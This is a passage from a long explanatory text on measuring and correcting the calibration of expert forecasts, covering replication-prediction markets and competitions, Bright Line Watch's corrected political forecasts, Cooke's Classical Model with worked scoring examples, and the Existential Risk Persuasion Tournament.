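The constant a shifts all the forecasts in the same direction. It is negative for an expert who tends to overestimate the probability that claims are true, and only a affects a forecast of 50%. The slope b controls how far the forecasts spread out from 50%. An overconfident expert has a slope below 1, which makes her extreme forecasts more moderate, and an underconfident expert has a slope above 1, which makes her forecasts more extreme. If b is zero, the expert's forecasts contain no information about which claims are true, and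 every corrected forecast is the same. A perfectly calibrated expert has a = 0 and b = 1, so the formula doesn't change her forecasts.

For the expert with twenty claims, the line must turn 80% into 60% and 40% into 30%, the shares of claims that proved true at each forecast. In log-odds, 1.39 must become 0.41 and −0.41 must become −0.85. The slope is (0.41 + 0.85)/(1.39 + 0.41), or about 0.70, and the intercept a is 0.41 − 0.70 × 1.39, or about −0.56. The slope is below 1 because she is overconfident, and a is negative because she is too ready to believe claims.

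If she gives a new claim 95%, its corrected log-odds are −0.56 + 0.70 × 2.94, or about 1.50, which is a probability of about 82%. A stated 50% becomes 36%. Because b is positive, the corrected forecasts stay in their original order, so her AUC doesn't change.

### What twenty claims can support

The 82% is less precise than it looks. The same calculation would have turned her 95% into 68% if five of her first ten claims had been true instead of six, and into 91% if seven had been true. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 24% to 98%, so these twenty claims provide almost no guidance on how to correct her 95% forecast.

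The correction to her 95% forecast is unreliable partly because the sample is small and partly because her record covers only forecasts of 40% and 80%. Outside that range, the correction assumes that the line stays straight, and any error in the slope has a larger effect farther from the data. Rare events require even more extrapolation. The same formula turns a stated probability of one in a thousand into about one in 220, based on twenty claims that she thought had at least a 40% chance of being true.

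An organiser can limit the damage by moving a and b only part of the way from 0 and 1 to their fitted values, or by fitting one correction to many experts at once. The second method works badly if the experts have different biases.

Neither remedy helps if the resolved claims are unrepresentative. A correction fitted to the cardiac-arrest patients with known outcomes would be of little use for those whose doctors withdrew life support. The expert may also change. If she has seen her results and become more cautious, a correction based on her old forecasts will make the new ones too timid.

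### A calibration line for replication markets

In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026), Vu and Faridani fitted a line of this kind to market forecasts for 70 studies in psychology, experimental economics and social science, using plain probabilities instead of log-odds. The line lay below perfect calibration, as expected from the markets' optimism, but the evidence that it differed from a = 0 and b = 1 was weak (p = 0.084). Seventy outcomes were barely enough to show that the markets needed a correction, and too few to estimate its size precisely.

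Vu and Faridani also built a forecast that uses no replication outcomes. They first estimated how large true effects tend to be in each field from the test statistics of the original studies, allowing for journals' preference for significant results. They could then calculate the likely true effects behind any p-value and average the replication's chance of success over them. This formula had a Brier score of 0.216, against 0.220 for the markets. It did better than the markets in economics (0.188 against 0.226), worse in social science (0.217 against 0.190) and the same in psychology (0.243). Because the better method varied by field, these scores are not enough to call either one more accurate. But the formula is far cheaper than a market, and its calibration line was close to perfect.

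The estimates are also a reason to doubt that one correction can work for several fields. If researchers repeat a study with the same sample size, a result with a p-value of 0.05 has about a 25% chance of replicating in experimental economics, 22% in psychology, and 10% among social-science experiments from *Science* and *Nature*. A forecaster calibrated on such results in economics would be much too optimistic about the *Science* and *Nature* experiments.

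### Three rounds of the Predicting Replicability Challenge

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), a public competition, tested automated forecasts on new claims. Teams received hundreds of outcomes from earlier replication projects and could build any kind of automated system, including ones based on language models. They then scored new claims from 0 to 1 for how likely they were to replicate. For each claim, teams saw details of the article, the text of the result and, where available, its effect size and p-value.

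| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with outcomes | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Source of the claims | SCORE | SCORE | Replicability Project: Health Behavior |
| Share that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams whose best model beat 0.25 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Replication rate of top-rated fifth minus bottom-rated fifth | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

In round 1, every team did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25. They all beat random numbers between 0 and 1, which have an expected score of 0.33, but only by avoiding some unjustified extremes. Claims replicated about half of the time whatever the models forecast. The slope b was therefore close to zero, and even an ideal correction would have replaced every forecast with the base rate of 52% and scored just under 0.25.

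The organisers then released the round 1 outcomes as training data, and round 2 went much better. The preprint *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and median accuracy from 51% to 63%. In its abstract, "nearly all" models beat 0.25, while the count of 15 out of 15 includes only each team's best model. Teams in the first round could submit up to three sets of forecasts, so choosing the best with hindsight flatters them a little, though it makes the failure of round 1 look worse.

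Access to outcomes from the same project is the most obvious explanation for the improvement, but the competition can't isolate its effect. Hundreds of outcomes from older projects had helped little, whereas teams made useful forecasts of other SCORE claims after receiving 132 outcomes from SCORE. However, seven of the 15 teams were new, and the returning teams had time to improve their methods.

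The best forecasts in round 2 still needed correcting. According to the Center for Open Science, claims in the three lowest bands replicated more often than their scores implied, and claims in the top band replicated less often, which is the pattern expected when the calibration slope is below 1. The organisers had set a target that automated forecasts should consistently score below 0.20 before they could be a viable way of assessing research.

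Round 3 was a harder test because its claims came from a different project. The models still ranked the claims fairly well, with 61% of the top-rated fifth replicating, compared with 29% of the bottom-rated fifth. Their calibration worsened more than their ranking did, especially among the claims they rated highest, and seven of the 15 teams did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. The Center for Open Science suggests this may be because the teams had learned to expect a replication rate about ten percentage points higher than Round 3's.

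As a rough calculation, suppose replication rates rose in even steps from the bottom-rated fifth to the top. Perfectly calibrated forecasts would then have scored about 0.222 in round 2 and 0.236 in round 3. Adding ten percentage points to every forecast would raise the round 3 score by 0.01, to 0.246. Even a small additional error would then make a team score worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25.

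With only 41 claims, though, the replication rate has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the fall from 55% to 46% may be due to chance. The top-rated fifth contains only about eight claims per team. Round 3 is therefore only suggestive evidence that the ability to rank claims carries over to a new source better than the probabilities do.

### Adjusting for a new base rate

If an organiser knows that the base rate has changed, she can adjust for it without refitting everything by adding the change in the base rate's log-odds to the log-odds of each forecast. If the base rate falls from 55% to 46%, the change is about −0.36, and a calibrated 70% forecast becomes 62%. This adjustment changes a in the correction line but not b.

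This adjustment assumes that only the mix of true and false claims has changed, and that each kind looks much the same to the forecaster as it did in the old set. That might hold for two sets of psychology experiments. It is less plausible when experts move from direct replications to tests of a theory in a new setting. Forecasters in the earlier study were right about such tests only half of the time.

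The organiser also has to know the new base rate. For claims that resolve slowly, she can estimate it from a random sample that someone pays to test early. If no claims of the new kind ever resolve, she must guess it, and any error in her guess will carry over into the corrected probabilities.

### Automated systems and mixed markets

Before the competition, SCORE had funded three automated systems of its own, called Synthetic Markets, MACROSCORE and A+. Synthetic Markets used prediction markets in which all the traders were computer programs. The methods across the three also included models of a paper's measurable features and analysis of the structure of its argument. Rajtmajer and colleagues designed the systems to predict what human experts would think of a claim. The systems' scores modestly resembled the distribution of human judgements, but they didn't separate claims that replicated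 from claims that failed to.

Recalibration can't repair a system's forecasts if the system attaches probabilities to the wrong claims, even when the spread of those probabilities matches an expert panel's. The human forecasts for SCORE did discriminate between claims, so they would be much better suited to recalibration.

Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, put people and programs in the same market. Their trading agents were trained on 402 past replications, 89 of them from SCORE. Each agent represented one past study and bought contracts on new papers that resembled it in 41 measured features. During training, agents that made money stayed in the market and produced slightly altered copies of themselves. In April 2023, researchers from six fields traded alongside these agents on 30 SCORE claims whose outcomes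 were not yet public, five from each field.

Of the 30 findings, 17 replicated. Final prices in the agent-only markets ranged only from 0.61 to 0.76, so these markets predicted that every finding would replicate. A volunteer reviewer on PREreview, writing with help from language models, points out that this is hard to distinguish from a constant forecast. The published prices give these markets a Brier score of 0.249. The mixed markets had a much wider range of prices but scored 0.246, the same as giving the base rate of 57% for every claim. They put 16 claims on the correct side of 50%, one fewer than the agent-only markets.

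For the 15 claims in economics, sociology and psychology, Chakravorti and colleagues also ran markets with people alone, which scored 0.244, compared with 0.258 for the mixed markets and 0.262 for the agents. These results don't support their conclusion that mixed markets "consistently" matched or outperformed the alternatives, though the ranking rests on 15 outcomes and could easily change with a new set of claims.

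The agents' errors by field show how a base rate can be mistaken for skill. They had more training data from psychology than from all other fields combined, yet psychology was their worst field, with an average error of 0.53. They gave nearly the same price in every field, so their error in each depended mostly on how many of its findings replicated, and only two of the five psychology findings did. These markets are more than three years old, and the second round of the competition is better evidence of what newer systems can do.

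### Correcting political scientists' pessimism

Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, regularly asks hundreds of political scientists how likely various events are. Most of the events are bad, such as election disputes that lead to more than ten deaths. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little checked 69 negative events with clear outcomes. The experts had given them an average probability of 45%, but 22% happened. The gap was wider in the October 2024 survey, where the average forecast was 44% and 11% of the events happened.

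Little corrected the forecasts with a more flexible version of the log-odds formula, modelling an event's log-odds as a smooth curve of the stated probability instead of a straight line. Little fitted one curve to individual experts' answers about past events and another to the median answer for each of those events.

| Forecasts | Brier score before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Individual experts | 0.20 | 0.14 |
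| Median of all experts | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Forecasting the observed rate of 22% for every event would have scored 0.17. The raw medians were no better than this base rate, which nobody knew in advance, and the corrected medians were much better. The experts did know which events were more likely, but their pessimism had hidden it. However, Little fitted the curves to the same events used to score them, so the corrected scores benefit from hindsight, as does the corrected row for the twenty claims. A fairer test would fit the curve to earlier surveys and score it on a later one.

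The record contains more than 17,000 forecasts, an average of 254 per event, but only 69 outcomes, many of them related to one another. Only one of the 40 events with a median below 50% happened, and 13 of the 16 with a median above 75% did. That leaves 13 events to determine how steeply the curve should rise between 50% and 75%, where the correction makes some of its largest changes. In the November 2024 forecasts, it lowered the probability that Trump would create a board to review and remove generals from 70% to 41%, and the probability that the Senate parliamentarian would be removed by June 2025 from 50% to 14%.

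A straight line through those two corrections would have an intercept (a) of about −1.8 and a slope (b) of about 1.7. The medians were too high overall and not extreme enough, though very high ones needed almost no correction. Individual experts, by contrast, were overconfident. Events they rated more than 90% likely happened only 61% of the time, and the lowest and highest bands of their forecasts imply a slope of roughly 0.7. The two probably differ because taking the median cancels out many individual errors, including those that produce extreme answers. An organiser therefore shouldn't apply a correction learned from individuals to a group's median, or the reverse.

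Some analysts routinely push group forecasts away from 50% to correct for this underconfidence. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* (2024) warns that doing so can add miscalibration if the forecasters share a biased starting point. For example, a slope of 1.7 with no change in *a* would raise a 70% forecast from Bright Line Watch's experts to 81%, while the correction fitted to their record lowers it to 41%.

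It is also unclear whether the experts are pessimistic about democracy or overestimate the chance that anything on a list will happen. Only nine of the 82 events in the surveys were not plainly bad for democracy, too few for Little to test which explanation is right. Forecasts of good events should be raised if the experts are pessimistic, but lowered if they overestimate every listed event.

Bright Line Watch has since used the correction on new forecasts. In February 2025 its experts gave a median probability of 51% to Trump invoking the Insurrection Act before 2026, while forecasters on Metaculus, a platform that rewards accuracy with prizes, gave 20%. Bright Line Watch's *Accelerated transgressions in the second Trump presidency* (2025) reports that, after correction, the two groups' forecasts of negative events corresponded closely. This is encouraging because Metaculus forecasters played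 no part in fitting the curve, but both groups could be wrong in the same way.

Corrected expert forecasts can differ from other forecasts of the same event. In Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), Metaculus forecasters gave a 45% chance that the president or another official would direct law enforcement not to enforce a court order in 2027–2028. The corrected expert forecast and three AI forecasts ranged from 11% to 24%.

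A change in the base rate could explain such a gap. Little's events come from surveys taken before Trump's second term. By August 2026, with more than four months to go, 11 of the 37 events (30%) that Bright Line Watch was tracking on Metaculus for 2025–2026 had happened. The two lists contain different events, so this doesn't prove that bad events have become more common. If they have, a correction based on earlier years will lower the experts' forecasts too far.

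In the July 2026 survey, experts also had to assume that a losing candidate for governor or senator refused to concede, and then judge what would follow. On average, they gave a 27% chance that the loser, or nobody, would be sworn in by the end of January 2027. Bright Line Watch thinks this is probably too high, since the same experts are usually pessimistic, but published the figure uncorrected because it had no past forecasts of that type to estimate a correction from.

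## Test questions whose answers are known

An organiser who has no past forecasts of the right type can create a track record for her experts. Along with the questions she needs help with, she asks them some questions from their field whose answers she already knows or will soon learn, and scores their responses to those questions.

The best-known method of this kind is the Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988. It is named after classical hypothesis testing because it treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis. The method spread from nuclear safety to volcanoes, public health and aviation, and analysts have used it in more than a hundred expert panels, according to Colson and Cooke's *Expert Elicitation* (2018).

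### Three numbers for every question

Experts in the Classical Model usually estimate quantities instead of judging whether claims are true. For one calibration question, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. The answer was 200 (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020, *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*).

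For each quantity, an expert states three values, called quantiles. She thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second (her median), and a 95% chance of being below the third. She therefore thinks there is a 90% chance that the answer lies between the first and third values.

The experts use the same format for the target questions, which are the ones the study is meant to answer. Most studies have about ten calibration questions. The organiser uses them to score each expert and decide how much weight to give each one when combining their answers to the target questions.

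### The calibration score

An expert's three quantiles divide the possible answers into four intervals. If her uncertainty is right, the true answers should fall into these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The organiser counts the actual shares, s₁ to s₄, and measures how far they are from the expected shares, p₁ to p₄, with a quantity called relative entropy:

I = Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ).

The mismatch I is zero when the shares match exactly, and an empty interval adds nothing to the sum. For an accurate expert who answers N independent questions, 2N × I approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability, under this distribution, that an accurate expert would show a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. It lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better.

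Suppose that two of ten true answers fall below an expert's 90% ranges, two fall above them, and the other six split evenly about her medians. The shares are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, so

I = 2 × 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) = 0.311.

Multiplying by 20 gives 6.2, and the calibration score is about 0.10. Her 90% ranges contained only 60% of the answers, but her score is above the conventional 5% threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. With the same shares over twenty questions, her score would be about 0.006.

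Her ranges are equally bad in both cases. The score falls because twenty answers give stronger evidence that the mismatch isn't bad luck. A calibration score therefore measures the strength of the evidence against an expert, not the size of her errors, so organisers can compare scores directly only between experts who answered the same number of questions. A high score may mean that her ranges are good or that she answered too few questions to show that they are bad.

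With ten questions, even the calculation is rough, because the chi-square distribution is a poor approximation for so few, as Hanea and Nane (2021) show in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*. An exact calculation, using the probabilities of all the ways ten answers can fall into the four intervals, gives this expert a score of about 0.06. A simpler test, which counts only the answers outside the 90% ranges, is harsher, since an accurate expert would have four or more misses only about 1% of the time. The calibration score is more lenient because it also covers how the answers split above and below her medians, where she did well.

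In *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, Cooke (2013) simulated experts with this severe degree of overconfidence. With ten questions, 54% of them scored below 0.05, but with five questions only 36% did. On ten questions, they beat a perfectly calibrated colleague 14% of the time. If an expert's 90% ranges contain 80% of the answers, even fifty questions can't reliably distinguish her from a perfectly calibrated expert, so ten can't establish that an expert is well calibrated. Early guidance recommended eight to ten calibration questions, but Hanea and Nane advise at least 15 in most studies.

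### Information, the cut-off and the weights

An expert can get a good calibration score with ranges so wide that they are useless. The information score rewards her for concentrating her probability. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains all the experts' quantiles and the true answer (if known), and extends it by 10% on each side. The score compares the expert's distribution with a flat one over that interval:

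information = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ),

where rₖ is the fraction of the whole interval that lies in her k-th part. If the interval runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 has an information score of 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 has 1.15. Halving the range roughly doubles the score. Width is not the only thing that counts, though. Answers of 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15, because they put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

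An expert whose calibration score reaches a cut-off gets a weight proportional to that score times her average information score. Any other expert gets zero weight. To set the cut-off, the analyst tries each expert's calibration score in turn and scores the resulting combined forecast on the calibration questions as if it came from another expert. The analyst then keeps the cut-off that gives the highest product of calibration and information. The cut-off also makes the scoring rule proper in the long run, but this doesn't guarantee that the rule is proper in a study with ten questions.

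The combined forecast is a weighted average of the experts' distributions, not of their quantiles. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the quantiles gives 5 to 6, a range that both experts consider very unlikely to contain the answer.

Calibration usually affects the weights more than information does. Suppose the overconfident expert has a calibration score of 0.10 and an information score of 1.15, while a colleague has 0.50 and 0.55. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.115 and 0.275, so their weights are 29% and 71%. If the first expert's calibration score fell to 0.006 with twenty questions and nothing else changed, her weight would drop to about 2%.

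The weights can also depend on differences that mean very little. In an example from Hanea and Nane, two experts give the same answers to ten questions, except that four of the first expert's medians are exactly right. By convention, the true values for these four questions count as falling in the interval below the median, so her calibration score is 0.39, while her colleague's is 0.83. Hanea and Nane warn against treating such a gap as a real difference in calibration, but if the two experts had equal information scores, she would get less than half her colleague's weight.

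### How real experts score

Colson and Cooke's review covers 33 studies conducted between 2006 and March 2015. Of the 320 experts, 87 (27%) had calibration scores above 0.05. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a third below 0.0001. An accurate expert would score below 0.05 only about one time in twenty, so bad luck cannot explain these results. Cooke and colleagues later extended the data to 49 studies and 530 experts, and about three-quarters scored below 0.05.

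These were established specialists answering questions about their own fields. Their colleagues could not reliably identify the good ones either. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another matched experience and publications but not performance. Confidence is a poor guide too. Experts who give narrower ranges tend to have lower calibration scores, according to Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future.

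Differences between experts might still come from fatigue, distraction or the particular choice of questions. To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned each panel's answers to each question among imaginary experts, 1,000 times per panel. If the differences were only noise, a real panel's average calibration score should exceed 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. They estimate that noise may explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

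Shuffling reproduced the worst experts' performance even less often than the best experts', so the method may be better at identifying people to ignore than people to rely on. The test also can't distinguish an expert who is generally poor at judging uncertainty from one whose answers to several related questions were spoiled by a single mistaken belief.

### Cross-validation and the out-of-sample penalty

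Colson and Cooke (2017) report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that performance weights beat equal weights on the calibration questions in 32 of the 33 studies. But the analysts had chosen the weights to do well on those questions, so the weights may be overfitted, reflecting chance features of the calibration questions that will not recur in the target questions.

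Researchers had obtained answers to the target questions for only two of the 45 studies up to 2006, and for none of the 33 later ones. So Colson and Cooke instead used cross-validation, which holds back some calibration questions as a substitute for the targets. In a study with ten calibration questions, they set the weights with eight and scored the combined forecast on the other two. They did this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight and averaged the results. Their out-of-sample index is the average product of calibration and information under performance weights, divided by the same average under equal weights.

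The index was above 1 in 26 of the 33 studies. If neither method were better, that many wins would happen only about once in a thousand times. The typical product for performance weights was 3.4 times that for equal weights on the questions used to set the weights, but only 1.4 times on held-back questions. The advantage shrank because some experts do well on eight questions by luck and get more weight as a result, but their luck doesn't carry over to the other two.

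Colson and Cooke use "out-of-sample penalty" to mean specifically the loss of calibration. In the 49 studies, performance-weighted forecasts had an average calibration score of 0.43 on held-back questions, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. The performance-weighted forecasts still scored higher on the index because they were much more informative. Cooke and colleagues consider the loss modest, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster should average about 0.5.

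That may be too generous, because nearly everyone scores fairly well with only two test questions. The chi-square formula gives an average of about 0.56 to a forecaster with perfectly calibrated ranges, 0.48 to one whose 90% ranges contain 80% of answers, and 0.33 to one whose ranges contain 60%. Studies differ in how many questions they hold back, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that performance-weighted forecasts are somewhat overconfident and equally weighted ones are close to calibrated. The main advantage of performance weights is much narrower ranges, which come with some loss of calibration, so someone who mainly wants calibrated answers has little reason to prefer them.

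The number of wins also depends on how analysts split the questions:

| Share of calibration questions used to set the weights | Studies in which performance weights won |
|---|---|
| 20% | 19 of 33 |
| 50% | 22 of 33 |
| 80% | 26 of 33 |
| 90% | 25 of 33 |

Cooke had earlier recommended keeping at least eight questions for the test, which is impossible if eight of ten are used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke's reason for the 80% split is that weights based on a few questions are unstable and differ greatly from the weights a study actually uses. This is sensible, and later results support their conclusion. Performance weights did better in 42 of the 49 studies, so if the earlier results did not change, they did better in all 16 added studies.

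An older form of cross-validation holds back one question at a time. The decision analyst Robert Clemen used it on 14 studies and found that performance weights won in nine, which could easily be chance. Cooke replied that this test is biased. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The two deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. But if one tail is held back, the remaining tosses favour the first expert. If each expert's weight is proportional to the probability their forecast gives those tosses, she gets four times as much weight as the second expert, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Each removal gives more weight to whoever was wrong about the removed question. Holding back two questions should cause a weaker version of the same bias, so the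 80% split may slightly understate the value of performance weights.

### Asian carp in Lake Erie

One of the 33 studies asked 11 fisheries specialists what would happen if Asian carp invaded Lake Erie. The 15 calibration questions included the biomass of walleye in the lake in 2011 and the share of fish in the diet of yellow perch. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* lists the experts' calibration scores. Nine of the 11 scored above 0.05, an unusually good result, but the lowest score was about 0.000002.

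The best cut-off was 0.76, the highest calibration score in the panel, so one expert received all the weight. Two others had slightly higher products of calibration and information (0.68 and 0.67, against 0.65), but their calibration scores of 0.53 and 0.62 were below the cut-off. Removing any one calibration question did not change the choice. But the differences between these scores are too small to mean much, and with 15 different questions another expert might have received the weight.

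On the questions used to choose the expert, her product was about seven times that of the equally weighted forecast. On held-back questions, the ratio was 2.0 by Colson and Cooke's index. Cooke's earlier analysis, which set the weights with one to six questions and tested them on the rest, gave 2.6. Performance weights kept a clear advantage here, though a much smaller one than in the original scores.

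In a study labelled "San Diego", however, performance weights had 1.7 times the product of equal weights on the original questions but only 0.44 times on held-back ones. Colson and Cooke suggest that such a result might justify using equal weights for that study. Across the 33 studies, the index was highest where the best expert was well calibrated, which makes sense, because weighting can't help much if a panel has no good expert.

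### Whether the calibration questions resemble the targets

Cross-validation shows that performance on some calibration questions predicts performance on others. It doesn't show that the same skill extends to the target questions, which are usually harder and may concern the distant future.

It is best to choose calibration questions close to the target questions. Hanea and Nane prefer predictions on the same subject that can be checked soon. If the target is the share of unvaccinated children in Europe in 2030, experts can estimate recent shares that an official report will publish next month. Unpublished past data on the same subject are a reasonable second choice, as are predictions on a related subject. Past data from a related subject are a last resort. For a new combination of parasite and oyster species, for example, organisers had to ask about the same parasite in another oyster species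 and a related parasite in the same oyster species.

General-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, do not work as test questions. Experts answer them no better than other people do, and their results do not predict how well they answer questions in their field. The question format also matters. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving quantiles tended to be worse at judging how strongly two quantities were related.

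Even well-chosen test questions can require very different knowledge from the target questions. Colson and Cooke's review describes another Great Lakes study, in which nine experts estimated commercial fish catches, spending on sportfishing and similar figures for 2006 before the official numbers appeared. The target questions included what those figures would have been if the St Lawrence Seaway had never opened and ships had brought no invasive species. Both sets of questions covered the same quantities in the same units, but an expert may know the fishing statistics well and still misjudge how invasive species affected them.

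Two of the nine experts received all the weight, 65% and 35%. The combined forecast had a calibration score of 0.93 on the 13 questions, compared with 0.04 for a forecast that weighted the experts equally. The equal-weight forecast's 90% ranges for the targets were also 34% wider on average. Because the targets are partly counterfactual, no outcome can show whether the narrower ranges were justified.

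Supporters of the Classical Model can fairly reply that the alternatives are worse. If the true values for fish catches in 2006 fall outside an expert's 90% ranges far too often, it would be strange to trust her 90% ranges for a world without invasive species. This is a better reason to ignore an expert who fails the test than to rely on one who passes.

### Ten questions with one cause

The calibration score assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose an expert forecasts inflation in ten countries and the price of oil then jumps. All ten answers may land near the top of her ranges or above them. The formula counts these as ten separate surprises, even though they all come from the jump in the oil price.

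In the simulations in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026), the usual score fell below 0.05 for up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when questions were related, when it should do so for 5%. In three real studies, on political violence, on terrorism and conflict, and on oil markets and growth, sets of 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

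The simplest correction replaces N in the formula with this effective number. If twenty questions count as twelve independent ones, the overconfident expert's score rises from 0.006 to about 0.06, which is enough to pass the usual threshold. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25 on Calleo's underlying scale, adding more questions of the same kind can never make the set count as more than about 15 independent ones.

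Correcting for dependence between questions weakens the finding that most experts are badly calibrated, though a score below 0.0001 would often survive the correction. Calleo reanalysed 45 published studies, assuming that each study's questions carried only as much information as half to four-fifths as many independent ones. This moved more than 5% of the weight between experts in 29–44% of the studies. Following the advice to choose questions close to the targets can make the dependence worse, because questions on one narrow subject are more likely to share a cause.

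### The cost of writing good questions

Organisers need detailed knowledge of the subject to write calibration questions, and specialists who help them can't serve on the panel. The answers must exist but be unavailable to the experts. Cooke and colleagues report that in a 2018 study of ice sheets, agreeing on the best questions took longer than thinking of them. They argue that much of this effort goes into making the target questions precise, which a good study must do anyway.

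Their own data suggest that equal weighting, which requires no calibration questions, captures much of the benefit of performance weighting, at least for single best estimates. On about 570 calibration questions, the simplest approach, averaging the experts' medians, had a typical error 1.46 times that of the median of an equally weighted combination of their full distributions, and 1.65 times that of the median under performance weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and combining their full distributions. Errors under equal weights were only about 13% larger than under performance weights, and even this probably overstates the advantage of performance weights, because the comparison uses the same questions that set them.

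### What changes for yes-or-no claims

Calibration is harder to test when an expert gives a single probability that a claim is true than when she gives three quantiles for a quantity. In the usual quantile format, she always gives a range that she considers 90% likely to contain the answer, whatever the units, so ten questions test that 90% ten times. Ten yes-or-no claims might receive ten different probabilities, so the organiser must group claims with similar probabilities and check each group separately.

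A similar formula works for such groups. It multiplies the relative entropy between the share of claims that were true and the stated probability by twice the number of claims in each group, then adds up the results. The chi-square distribution then has one degree of freedom per group. For the expert with twenty claims (six of ten true at 80%, three of ten at 40%), the total is 2.5 and the calibration score is 0.28. With eighty claims and the same shares true, her score would be 0.006.

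In 1991, Cooke proposed a version of the model for yes-or-no claims. It uses entropy instead of the information score, so probabilities near 0 or 1 count as more informative. Hanea and Nane note that this version needs many more calibration questions, has had few applications and is missing from the standard software. They also advise against mixing yes-or-no and quantile questions, so an organiser with yes-or-no targets should not rely on weights from quantile questions.

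The Brier score is an obvious alternative, but Cooke objects that it mixes calibration with other qualities. In his example, two forecasters each give 100 days a 5% chance of rain, 100 days 15%, and so on up to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it never rains when she says less than 50% and always rains when she says more. She is badly calibrated but has the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17. Her forecasts also discriminate perfectly between wet and dry days, and most people would rather have them. Murphy's decomposition of the score answers much of the objection by reporting calibration and discrimination separately.

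In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) used a logarithmic score instead, with language models as the experts. Seven models gave probabilities for the options in multiple-choice questions, and their scores on a fifth of the questions set their weights for the rest. On the harder of two tests, the weighted panel chose the right answer 87.8% of the time, compared with 83.8% for equal weights and 88.0% for the best single model. Weighting reduced the harm from weaker models but did not improve on the best one. With three strong models, the gain over equal weights was only two percentage points. The calibration and target questions came from the same subjects in the same test, so the results do not show whether such weights would work for other kinds of target.

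An organiser can sometimes turn a yes-or-no claim into a quantity, for example by asking how high the water would have to rise before a dam failed instead of whether the dam would survive a three-metre flood. If an expert answers four, six and nine metres, with four as her 5% quantile, she gives failure at three metres a probability of less than 5%. That probability could be 4% or one in ten thousand, depending on the shape the analyst assumes for the lowest part of her distribution. Ten calibration questions can't check that shape, because a well-calibrated expert will usually have at most one true answer fall below her 5% quantiles.

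## Near-term accuracy as a guide to long-range forecasts

An organiser can't score forecasts about the year 2100 for decades, but can ask the same people about the next three years and score those answers. If the people who prove right about the near future also agree about the distant one, others can use their record to decide whom to believe. Suppose the quarter of a panel that was most accurate on the short-range questions puts the risk of some catastrophe at 1%, and the least accurate quarter puts it at 10%. Someone with no view of her own would then have a reason to lean towards 1%.

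Forecasting skill carries over between questions of the same kind. *Forecasting Social Science*, an analysis of 53,298 forecasts across 100 research projects, found that people who predicted one study's results well tended to do well on other studies too. Forecasters' track records can help us choose between views of 2100 only if this skill also lasts over decades and extends to catastrophes, and if good and bad forecasters give different answers about 2100.

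Some analysts already rely on track records when choosing between long-range forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) favours superforecasters' estimates of biological catastrophe over those of domain experts, partly because of track-record evidence, which it describes as scant. Superforecasters are people selected for their unusually accurate forecasts, mostly about geopolitics, in earlier tournaments.

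### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such risks, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, was an attempt to do better. It brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts to answer 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Some questions would resolve within three years and others not until 2100. Participants earned rewards for persuasive arguments and for accuracy, which on the long-range questions meant predicting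 one another's forecasts.

AI experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about the risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor quote median probabilities of human extinction from AI by 2100 of 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters. The experts also disagreed among themselves, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 0.25% to 12%. Months of argument changed few minds, so a track record that favoured one side would have been very useful.

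By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

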